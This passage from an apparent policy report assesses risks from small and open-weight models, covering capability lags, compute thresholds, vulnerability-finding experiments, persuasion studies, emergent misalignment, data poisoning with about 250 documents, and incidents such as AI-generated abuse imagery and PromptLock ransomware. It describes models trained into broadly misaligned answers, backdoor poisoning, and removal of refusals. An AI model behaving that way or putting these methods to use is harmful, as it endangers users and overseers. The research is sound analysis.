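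Puri's policy conclusion still holds after the correction. A limit tight enough to prevent the disinformation campaign would also prevent the protein research and the training of the recommendation engine, and a looser limit would probably prevent only those two. But this concerns the computing people need to use a model, whereas the thresholds in SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act count the operations used to train one. Puri observes that the small models in the study all fall below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the Act's extra duties would not apply to their developers.

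### How far open-weight models trail

The best-known estimates of capability lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap from 1 January to 28 May at four months. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. That day's lag was the number of days since that date.

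"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as matching an older leading model if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Epoch thinks even these figures may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and the index leaves out models with too few public results. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones. On that basis, a four-month gap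 would be nearly eight months. The post adds that some of the difference may come from outside companies hosting the open models badly.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber abilities. The lag was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, each attempted five times. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models of February 2026. The 7-month figure comes from longer exercises in which a model must attack a simulated company network on its own. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as a closed model from November 2025.

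AISI regards the longer exercises as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or lack of planning. The simulated networks also had no defenders. But AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

Open-weight models can trail closed models by only a few months and still be much less capable. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 appeared, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models from before those jumps, and AISI warns that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will make a similar jump. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber ability of any open-weight model at its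 release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model. It beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Other estimates for cyber ability are similar. The Decoder reports a Lyptus Research estimate of about 5.7 months, and in October 2026 Epoch AI placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's estimate is longer than AISI's lower figure, but the two organisations use different tests, so the lag has not necessarily grown.

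### Models that fit on one card

These lags measure how soon an ability becomes available in a downloadable model of any size. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open-weight model in Epoch's data from May, has a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI tested alongside GLM-5.2, has 1.6 trillion. Intelligibberish's *Open Weight LLM Showdown Week 16* (2026), a blog's guide to running models at home, leaves both out of its rankings because they need a server. An ability that can be downloaded after four months may therefore take longer to reach a model that people can run at home.

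These models can still take a modest amount of compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, the version before K2.6, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a seventeenth of the SB 1047 threshold and also below the European one. A government that judged models by compute alone would have treated one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2026 as minor.

The lag of 6 to 12 months mentioned earlier is Epoch AI's latest estimate for models that people can run at home, and it dates from August 2025. Epoch compared models that fit on a single gaming graphics card with frontier models on four measures, including a test of difficult science questions. On that test, EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters from July 2025, scored 74 percent, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent. The best score by August 2025 was 87 percent.

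Epoch's index allows a more recent comparison. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored about 145 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored about 147 in April 2025, so on the best estimates the smaller model was still behind after ten months. However, the likely range for the Qwen model, 141 to 151, is wide enough to include o3's score. A lag of around a year looks plausible for general benchmarks, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

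The lag may be longer for harder work. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman, who builds systems for running models locally, predicted that a single gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, towards the end of 2027. He called this conservative. If his prediction and AISI's estimate both hold, small models would reach that level of cyber ability about 22 to 25 months after the closed frontier did. This figure combines one practitioner's guess with one measurement, but it shows how much the estimated lag changes when only small models are considered.

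| Models compared with the frontier | Ability | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, any size (Epoch AI) | General | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Open-weight, any size (AISI) | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight, any size (Epoch AI) | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Able to run on one gaming card (Epoch AI) | General | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

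### How quickly a fixed threshold erodes

Improving training methods also change the level of ability that a fixed compute threshold marks, and a short calculation shows how quickly. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is:

years = log(C₀ ÷ C₁) ÷ log(r)

Suppose training a model with a given ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. With r = 3, it will take 10^25 FLOP after log(10) ÷ log(3), or about 2.1 years. The table also gives the time until it takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount in the earlier example of a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

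| Yearly reduction in compute | Years to 10^25 FLOP | Years to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A threefold reduction is close to the usual estimate for language models, which comes from earlier work by Epoch AI's researchers, and sixfold is a middle case. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, proposes the 60-fold figure. That figure is for the compute needed to reach a level somebody else has already reached, which can fall faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier. It is tentative, as the "might" in the title suggests, and a forum post has not been through the checks of a published study.

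Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and its June 2023 version scores about 122 on the index. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small model that came out 15 months after GPT-4, took 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP and scores about 120. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. The training compute used to reach roughly the same score therefore fell 49-fold, or about 20-fold a year. Epoch's data on individual models can't settle the rate, because another pair could give a very different one. Equal scores on an index also don't guarantee equal ability at any particular task.

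The calculation also assumes that training accounts for all the compute an ability requires. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that this was once a fair approximation but is less accurate now, because reasoning models shift some of that compute from training to use. The table's last column also treats compute as the only constraint, but a model with 30 billion parameters may be too small to hold all the knowledge an ability needs, however efficiently it is trained.

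Meanwhile, frontier training compute doubles about every six months, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. After two years at that pace, the largest runs would use 16 times as much compute. Over the same period, the compute needed for an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would fall to a ninth of that, even at the slowest of the three rates. The threshold would still cover the newest frontier models, but it would miss models trained with less compute that are as capable as the ones it first covered.

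### Whether the interval matters

The length of a lag doesn't depend on whether the ability is dangerous. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by about seven months at reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture, which is close to its estimate for cyber ability. A small model that matches last year's frontier on general benchmarks matters for safety only if last year's frontier models could already help someone do serious harm. Establishing that requires tests of specific dangerous abilities, which a general index can't replace.

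AISI also treats the lag in cyber ability as time for defenders to prepare, but its tests measure only how long the lag lasts, not what defenders do during it. Some defenders may have no access to the best closed models, and a fix protects people only once it reaches their machines. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. In such a case, users are still exposed even though the developer has used the lag to find and fix the flaw. To learn how much a lag of four or seven months protects users, researchers would need to record how many systems receive fixes within that time.

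## Tests of what smaller models can do and how safely they behave

Researchers have tested small models for several worrying abilities, most thoroughly finding software flaws and political persuasion. They have also tested how easily harmful training or tampered data changes a model's behaviour. These tests are better evidence about danger when they closely resemble real-world tasks, and the best-known test used a much easier task than its headline result suggests.

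### Eight models and a FreeBSD flaw

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to a limited group of organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic described several flaws the model had found. One had been in FreeBSD, a free operating system, for 17 years, and let an outsider take full control of machines running a file-sharing service. Another had been in OpenBSD, a related system, for 27 years.

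Within two days, the security firm AISLE replied that much cheaper models could do much of the same work. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, sets out the evidence. AISLE took the faulty function out of the FreeBSD code, added a note on what it does and where its input comes from, and asked eight models to look for security flaws. Each model got one request and no tools. All eight identified that the function copies data from the network into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that the data fits. Seven rated the flaw critical, and one rated it high.

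Fort gives most prominence to the smallest model, GPT-OSS-20b, which he describes as having 3.6 billion active parameters. This open-weight model from OpenAI has about 20 billion parameters in total but uses only the active ones for each token, which explains its price of 11 cents per million tokens. It still needs memory for all 20 billion, but when compressed they take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card.

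Some of the eight models were large or closed. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is a closed model. Of the models whose size Fort gives, only GPT-OSS-20b is below the 30-billion limit, though Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B barely exceed it.

The same eight models did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw, which involves a subtle error in how the program compares very large numbers. AISLE had told the models to consider this kind of error, but only GPT-OSS-120b, which has 120 billion parameters, worked out the whole problem. Kimi K2 worked out part of it, GPT-OSS-20b failed, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

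In another test, AISLE showed more than 25 models a short program that appears to have a classic security flaw but is harmless. GPT-OSS-20b recognised this, while many larger and more expensive models raised a false alarm. GPT-OSS-120b and Gemma 4 31B also got it wrong. Fort concludes that ability in cybersecurity is "jagged", meaning it does not rise smoothly with a model's size or price. The results show that a small model can beat a large one on a particular question, but this was only one question. AISLE also first ran the test in May 2025, and Fort thinks the program was almost certainly in the large models' training data.

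### Repaired code and false alarms

A model that calls all code faulty will find every flaw, so a reader of AISLE's article tried GPT-OSS-20b on the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. The model still reported the flaw. Fort called this a fair test and repeated it with six models, running each one three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

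Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, one of them faulty, and a model flags the faulty one and two-thirds of the rest. Only one of its 667 alarms would be correct. The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower than two-thirds, because the repaired function still closely resembles a faulty one. But even a 5 percent rate would produce about 50 false alarms for each real flaw.

GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes on either version. That is encouraging, but three runs on repaired code are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A model that raised a false alarm half the time would still get all three right one time in eight.

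The forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* raises two further objections. First, AISLE had already done the searching, since the models saw only the function with the flaw and not the millions of lines of code in an operating system. Second, recognising a flaw is much easier than building an attack that uses it, since the attacker must also get past a modern system's other protections.

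AISLE asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and Fort considers several of their answers plausible. None of the models found the solution Mythos used for the hardest part, and AISLE did not test whether any of their ideas would work. Fort accepts both limits. He does not claim that open models can find and exploit such a flaw on their own, and he describes the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully automatic search. But he argues that a well-designed search program would narrow down the code before passing it to a model, as AISLE's own product does.

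### Searching whole files

Semgrep, another security company, tested the harder task in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) by giving models the entire file containing each flaw and asking them to find the vulnerability. It used three leading closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two models it counts as open-source (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus). Each model made eight attempts at each flaw, or 80 attempts in all, and none produced a fully correct finding.

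Some models came close. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function and part of the problem in two of its eight attempts. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven attempts and Qwen 3.6-plus in one, but each time they reported something else first. On the OpenBSD file, Qwen named the right function in all eight attempts, though only once as its main finding, while Opus missed it every time.

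When Semgrep showed the models only the faulty FreeBSD function, all three closed models identified it as the problem in every attempt, and Qwen did so in seven of eight. Isolating the code therefore made the task much easier, as AISLE's critics had said. Several large models failed the whole-file task, but Semgrep did not test GPT-OSS-20b or the other small models in AISLE's experiment, so its results don't show how much worse a small model would do. Semgrep's results for DeepSeek on the single function are also unreliable, because its text and tables are inconsistent.

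In *System Over Model*, Fort responded to the objection about isolated code with a simple scanner. For each file, a cheap model writes a briefing on where outside data enters, looks for flaws with the help of worked examples, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times. During the review, the model can search the rest of the code. AISLE tested six models in the scanner on the complete 1,653-line FreeBSD file and on the repaired version.

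| Model | Found the flaw | Correctly passed the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 2 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Both companies tested GPT-5.4. With Semgrep's plain request, it partly identified the FreeBSD flaw in two of eight attempts, and with AISLE's scanner it found the flaw in all three runs. The companies scored answers differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the large difference suggests that the surrounding software matters a great deal. GPT-OSS-20b had raised a false alarm on the repaired function every time, but it raised none once the scanner made it review its findings.

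AISLE then ran the scanner with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model in that series, on about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the automatic review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from more capable coding assistants, and found that some were real and previously unreported. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the FreeBSD security team was still investigating another, about 26 years old, when Fort wrote. All the computing for the project, including the tests of the six models, cost less than $100.

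This is better evidence than the original test because nobody had told the model where to look, but it has limits. GPT-5.4 nano is a closed model of undisclosed size. AISLE knew about the FreeBSD flaw when it designed the scanner, and tuned the worked examples to the same broad type of flaw. The scanner reliably found only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE had already found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program. Fort's results table also doesn't include the OpenBSD flaw that most models had failed on before.

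In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside security trainer writing as clearbluejar also tried the scanner with two models that run at home, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B. The test covered the part of FreeBSD that contains the flaw, about 50 files and 20,000 lines. On the first run, neither model's final list included the flaw. Gemma described a safety check that the code does not contain. GPT-OSS-20b identified the flaw correctly in one of three reviews but gave uncertain answers in the other two, so the scanner dropped it.

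Repeating the scans and reviews changed the results. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b kept the finding in 11 of 14 repeated reviews. A single run is therefore poor evidence that a small model lacks an ability, especially when another run costs almost nothing.

The false alarms were harder to get rid of. Gemma's final list had 30 findings, but when clearbluejar checked them against the code, only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the famous FreeBSD flaw. An extra step required the same model to show that an attacker could reach each suspected flaw, which reduced the list to five. When clearbluejar ran this step separately on the FreeBSD flaw, the model kept it in all five runs. Someone still had to check the remaining findings by hand.

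These experiments support the claim that a small model can help find some serious flaws cheaply if a skilled person puts it inside a good search program and checks the results. This is useful to both defenders and attackers, but attackers may be better able to tolerate a tool that misses most flaws, because they need only one while defenders have to deal with every serious one. Both still need someone who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm, and attackers must also build a working attack.

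AISLE and Semgrep both sell security products, and each reached a conclusion that suits its business. Fort concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model, and Semgrep recommends using conventional software to select suspicious code before a language model examines it. The conclusions are similar, and clearbluejar, who sells a course on building such systems, agrees with them. Their commercial interests don't make them wrong, and Fort and clearbluejar published their code so that others can repeat the work. But none of these tests included Mythos, so they don't measure how far the small models remain behind it.

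### Completing a simulated attack

Real attacks on an organisation usually take many steps after the attacker exploits the first flaw. In one of AISI's simulated company networks, a model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

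A long chain of steps magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model gets one try at each step and that all steps are equally hard. Its chance of finishing is then its success rate per step raised to the power of 32:

chance of finishing = p³²

A model that succeeds at each step of a 32-step attack 96 percent of the time will finish about 27 percent of its attempts. At 90 percent per step, it will finish about 3 percent, and at 80 percent, less than one in a thousand. This calculation is simplified, because real models can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. But it shows how two models that seem similar when each answers one question about one function could still differ greatly in their ability to carry out a whole attack.

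The exercise was easier than many real attacks because the network had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI gave it access to the network at the start. AISI concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but does not know whether it could attack well-defended ones.

AISI did not publish results for any model small enough to run at home. The closest comparison is with large open-weight models, which trail by several months, as the previous section described. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then got stuck. An attacker could have afforded to try repeatedly. AISI estimates that a full attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6. Repeated attempts help if a model succeeds occasionally, but achieve little if it always gets stuck at the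 same place.

In cybersecurity, then, the case for worrying about small models is strongest for finding possible flaws early in an attack and weakest for carrying out a long attack without human help. A criminal who can do the later steps themselves could still benefit from a model that finds flaws.

### Persuasion and model size

Persuasion may need much less ability than a network attack. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 language models in an experiment with 25,982 American adults. Each participant in the main groups read one message of 150 to 250 words on a political issue, written by a model or a person, and then rated their agreement with its position on a 100-point scale. A control group gave its ratings without reading a message. The difference between the groups' average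 ratings measures how persuasive the messages were.

Larger models were more persuasive on average. Across all 24 models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 2.9 points in persuasiveness (1.26 points for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of the parameter count). Each further gain of that size requires another tenfold increase, so the benefit per added parameter shrinks quickly.

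That average covers a very wide range of model sizes, starting at 70 million parameters, and doesn't show how early the gains level off. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models at the time of the experiment in spring 2024. A logarithmic curve fitted the data less well than one that flattens more sharply. The sharper curve implies that a model of 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one of 300 billion.

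Hackenburg and colleagues suggest a reason: the smallest models often failed to write clear messages that stayed on the subject and argued for the right side, and once a model could do this reliably, extra size added little. The leading models already had the highest possible score for completing the task, so they could not improve on it. This explanation is tentative because the experiment did not vary task completion separately from size. A difference that is not statistically significant may also be real but too small for the experiment to detect.

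Conversation gives a more capable model more opportunity to use its advantages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British participants each discussed politics with one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 1.59-point gain in persuasion. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations to train, and GPT-4.5 took perhaps 280 times as many. At the average rate, that difference would correspond to a gain of about 3.9 points.

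Training after the main stage had effects of similar size. Two versions of GPT-4o, which probably had the same training compute, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a program that chose, at each turn, the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 options. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

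A modified version of GPT-4o selected the small model's replies, so the complete system was not small, and the result does not establish that a model small enough for a laptop can match a frontier model at persuasion. The researchers also trained the small model directly on 9,000 successful conversations, which would have let it work alone, but this brought no significant gain. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can make a small model considerably more persuasive without retraining it from scratch.

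In the group's more recent paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments and found that frontier models beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. In a test with real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

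Much of the models' advantage came from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted a model to human length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

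None of these experiments included a small model. Still, small models can also write quickly and at length, and if false claims persuade about as well as true ones, a poorer grasp of facts may not make these models much less persuasive. This is an inference from the frontier results, and a direct comparison could refute it, because messages written quickly but repetitive or confused might be much less persuasive.

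The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the average effect of talking to a model had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few people would give that much attention to a stranger's political messages. The researchers note that in mass persuasion, how many people see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is. That favours cheap models, since a propagandist could send far more messages for the same money, although platforms' account checks may limit how many arrive.

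### Specialised biological models

Training compute is an especially poor guide to risk in biology. Training AlphaFold took only a millionth of the compute in SB 1047's threshold, and President Biden's lower threshold for biological models covered a model that was not clearly riskier than others.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes published assessments of individual biological tools, which judged that roughly a quarter of the leading ones had a high potential for misuse. More than half of those were fully open, and very few biological tools of any kind had safeguards. The ratings reflect experts' judgement of what a tool could contribute to a harmful project, not how often anyone succeeds with it.

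A biological model usually produces a prediction or a design, and someone still has to make the thing and get it to work. Many of these tools also require specialist knowledge, so they may help a trained scientist more than a beginner. A general model could reduce that difference by explaining how to use them. These are reasons to judge biological tools by what they do, and to keep the checks on DNA orders described earlier, whatever the model's size.

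### When narrow training spreads

A model can also be unsafe because of how it tends to behave. In 2025, researchers found that training a language model on one narrow kind of harmful example could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They call this emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to give bad medical advice might say that AI should rule over people when asked about its hopes for the future.

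Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, found emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They trained models from several families on harmful advice about medicine, money or sport, then asked them general questions. The share of misaligned answers ranged from under 10 percent in the smallest models to about 40 percent in some larger ones. The smallest models' rates are harder to interpret because those models also gave more incoherent answers, and a model that can't answer consistently may not express a harmful attitude consistently either.

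How often a model gives misaligned answers also depends on the subject of its harmful training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three such models on 168 questions outside their training subjects, asking each question eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 percent of the time, the sports model 27.3 percent and the financial model 34.5 percent. Because rates can differ by several percentage points between models of the same size, a fair comparison of small and large models would need to use the same harmful examples and the same questions.

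These experiments show that a model need not be very capable to develop a broadly harmful pattern of behaviour. If anything, the reported rates suggest that small models are less prone to it than larger ones. Researchers deliberately trained these models on harmful examples, so the rates don't measure how often an ordinary small model misbehaves. The rates also reflect alarming answers to questions, which are different from harmful actions.

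### Poisoned documents and refusals

Developers train models on text from the internet, so somebody could publish documents designed to give future models a hidden fault, which is called data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. The largest model did not resist poisoning better than the smallest, even though it learned from more than 20 times as much text and the poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of it.

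If the share of poisoned text had determined the result, an attacker would have needed more than 5,000 documents to affect the largest model as much as 250 affected the smallest. The finding removes one reason to think larger models are safer, without giving any reason to think smaller ones are. It covers models up to 13 billion parameters, far below the frontier, and the main test used a fairly harmless fault that made the model produce nonsense after a particular phrase. It is unknown whether the number of documents needed stays constant for much larger models or more dangerous faults.

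Refusals are a more familiar sign of safety. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on cyber tasks, safeguards rarely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but the refusals did not persist when AISI repeated the task. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 are both very large, so small models are not the only ones that lack firm refusals.

AISI points out that users can often remove a downloaded model's refusals, so an open-weight model's refusal rate describes only how it behaves when used as supplied. The rate is much more useful for judging the risk from a teenager who asks a harmful question on impulse than the risk from a determined criminal. Refusal rates are also harder to compare across model sizes because developers choose how much safety training to give each model. If a small model rarely refuses, its developer's priorities may explain this more than the limits of its size.

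### Tendency and ability

Unsafe behaviour makes a model dangerous only if the model can do damage. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

expected harmful outcomes = tasks × chance of attempting harm × chance of success

The next table uses invented figures for a weak model that often tries to do something harmful and a strong model that seldom does.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
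| Tasks | 1 million | 1 million |
| Chance of attempting harm | 8% | 1% |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 20% |
| Expected harmful outcomes | 80 | 2,000 |

The strong model causes 25 times as many harmful outcomes per task, although it behaves eight times better. But the weak model is cheap, and the totals would be equal if people used it for 25 million tasks and the strong model for 1 million. The formula also leaves out severity. The strong model might cause harms that the weak one never could, and then no amount of additional use would make the weak model as dangerous.

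The formula works differently when a person wants to cause harm. That person supplies the intention, so the model's own tendencies matter only if they hinder the person, and they do little to hinder someone who has removed the model's refusals. The risk then depends mainly on how much the model adds to what the person could already do. A small model working alone probably adds little at present to a long attack on a company network, but it may add nearly as much as a frontier model when the task is writing thousands of persuasive messages.

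How capable a model must be to cause serious damage also depends on the access people give it. An assistant that can only answer questions needs considerable skill, but a small model with permission to change a company's files could destroy years of records by misunderstanding one instruction.

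## Harm recorded from smaller and larger models in use

Incidents outside the laboratory show what people have done with AI models and, in one recent case, what AI agents did without anyone asking. Investigators seldom learn exactly which model was involved, so its size is often unknown. The evidence is strongest for fake sexual images and a few break-ins to computer systems, and much weaker for fraud.

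### Fake sexual images

DeepNude, a 2019 app, turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. According to Puri, it used a variant of pix2pix, a lightweight image model that runs on ordinary hardware. Such models have well under a billion parameters. The app's creator withdrew it soon after the press reported on it, but copies still exist. Puri links them to sexual extortion, in which criminals threaten to publish an image unless the victim pays.

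Better image models followed in 2021 and 2022. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the open-source diffusion models of those years as a major step, because people without technical skill could now misuse them. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in stages to produce a picture that matches a description. The first version of Stable Diffusion, one of the best known, has about a billion parameters.

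In *Harm without limits*, the Internet Watch Foundation (2026) reports that offenders customise such models by training a small set of extra parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. This can take as little as 15 minutes on an ordinary laptop. The resulting files work offline and are easy to share. In December 2025, the foundation's analysts found 202 customised models on a single dark-web forum, some made to imitate known victims of abuse.

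These offenders prefer open models. The foundation's analysts have seen them warn each other against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because they fear the company could trace them, and some forums ban members who try to use such services. This is unusually direct evidence that a group of criminals prefers models whose use nobody can monitor. But these offenders take particular care to hide, so the evidence may not apply to a teenager who uses a phone app.

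In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. How fast this material grew that year depends on what one counts. The first two rows below use figures from the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), and the third row follows from them by subtraction. The last row comes from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

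| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | about −35% |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | +154% |

If the foundation counted the same way in both years, still images fell by about a third while videos rose from almost none to thousands. Still images have since risen again. Analysts assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). That half-year count is well above the total for all of 2025 and slightly below the implied total for all of 2024.

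According to the foundation's page *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, AI-generated pictures made up only about 1 percent of the 449,298 abuse images the foundation acted on in 2025. The number of images is a poor guide to the number of victims, because one offender may generate many images of the same child. Reports from children are a better guide. A British service that blocks such pictures received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed the images were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that ordinary photo editing may have produced some of these images.

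Many of the victims know the person responsible. In a Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward, and the authorities identified 11 boys who had made or shared the images. In South Korea the following year, Telegram networks circulated thousands of fake images of people from more than 200 schools and universities, and from the military. More than 80 percent of those arrested were teenagers. The Internet Watch Foundation, which describes both cases, doesn't identify the models used. Even a hosted app may depend on a small model running on the operator's own server.

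Leading developers' products have caused the same kind of harm. In January 2026, the British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of women and children on the social network X. Offenders who fear detection may prefer open models, but many other people will use whichever model is convenient.

### Voice cloning and other fraud

A criminal who has a recording of someone's voice can use a model to imitate it, then call a relative or an employee and ask for money. Small models are probably good enough for this. Puri cites an experiment in which listeners detected only about 60 percent of the artificial recordings in a set made with lightweight models, one of which had fewer than 10 million parameters. But Puri notes that reports of real attacks rarely include the name of the model the criminals used.

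Estimates of how often AI voice fraud happens are also imprecise. In a 2023 survey by McAfee, which sells protection against online fraud, 25 percent of adults said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Several respondents could be reporting the same scam, and some may not have known that a voice was artificial.

Figures for email fraud have a similar problem. Puri cites the $2.9 billion in losses that the FBI recorded in 2023 from scams in which criminals impersonate a company's staff or suppliers, and writes that the FBI named generative AI as a key driver. However, the FBI had recorded about $2.7 billion for 2022, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of November that year, so criminals evidently didn't need language models to steal most of this money. Another company, SlashNext, reported a 1,265 percent rise in phishing between October 2022 and September 2023. The timing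 fits the spread of chatbots, but a count of fraudulent messages doesn't show who or what wrote them.

The fraud figures are therefore compatible with a large role for small models, for hosted models, or little effect from either. They do show that the crimes are common, which matters if small models make them cheaper to commit.

### Malware that calls a language model

In August 2025, the security firm ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. PromptLock used GPT-OSS-20b, the small open-weight model that AISLE later tested on the FreeBSD flaw. The discovery looked like strong evidence that criminals had begun to use small models in attacks.

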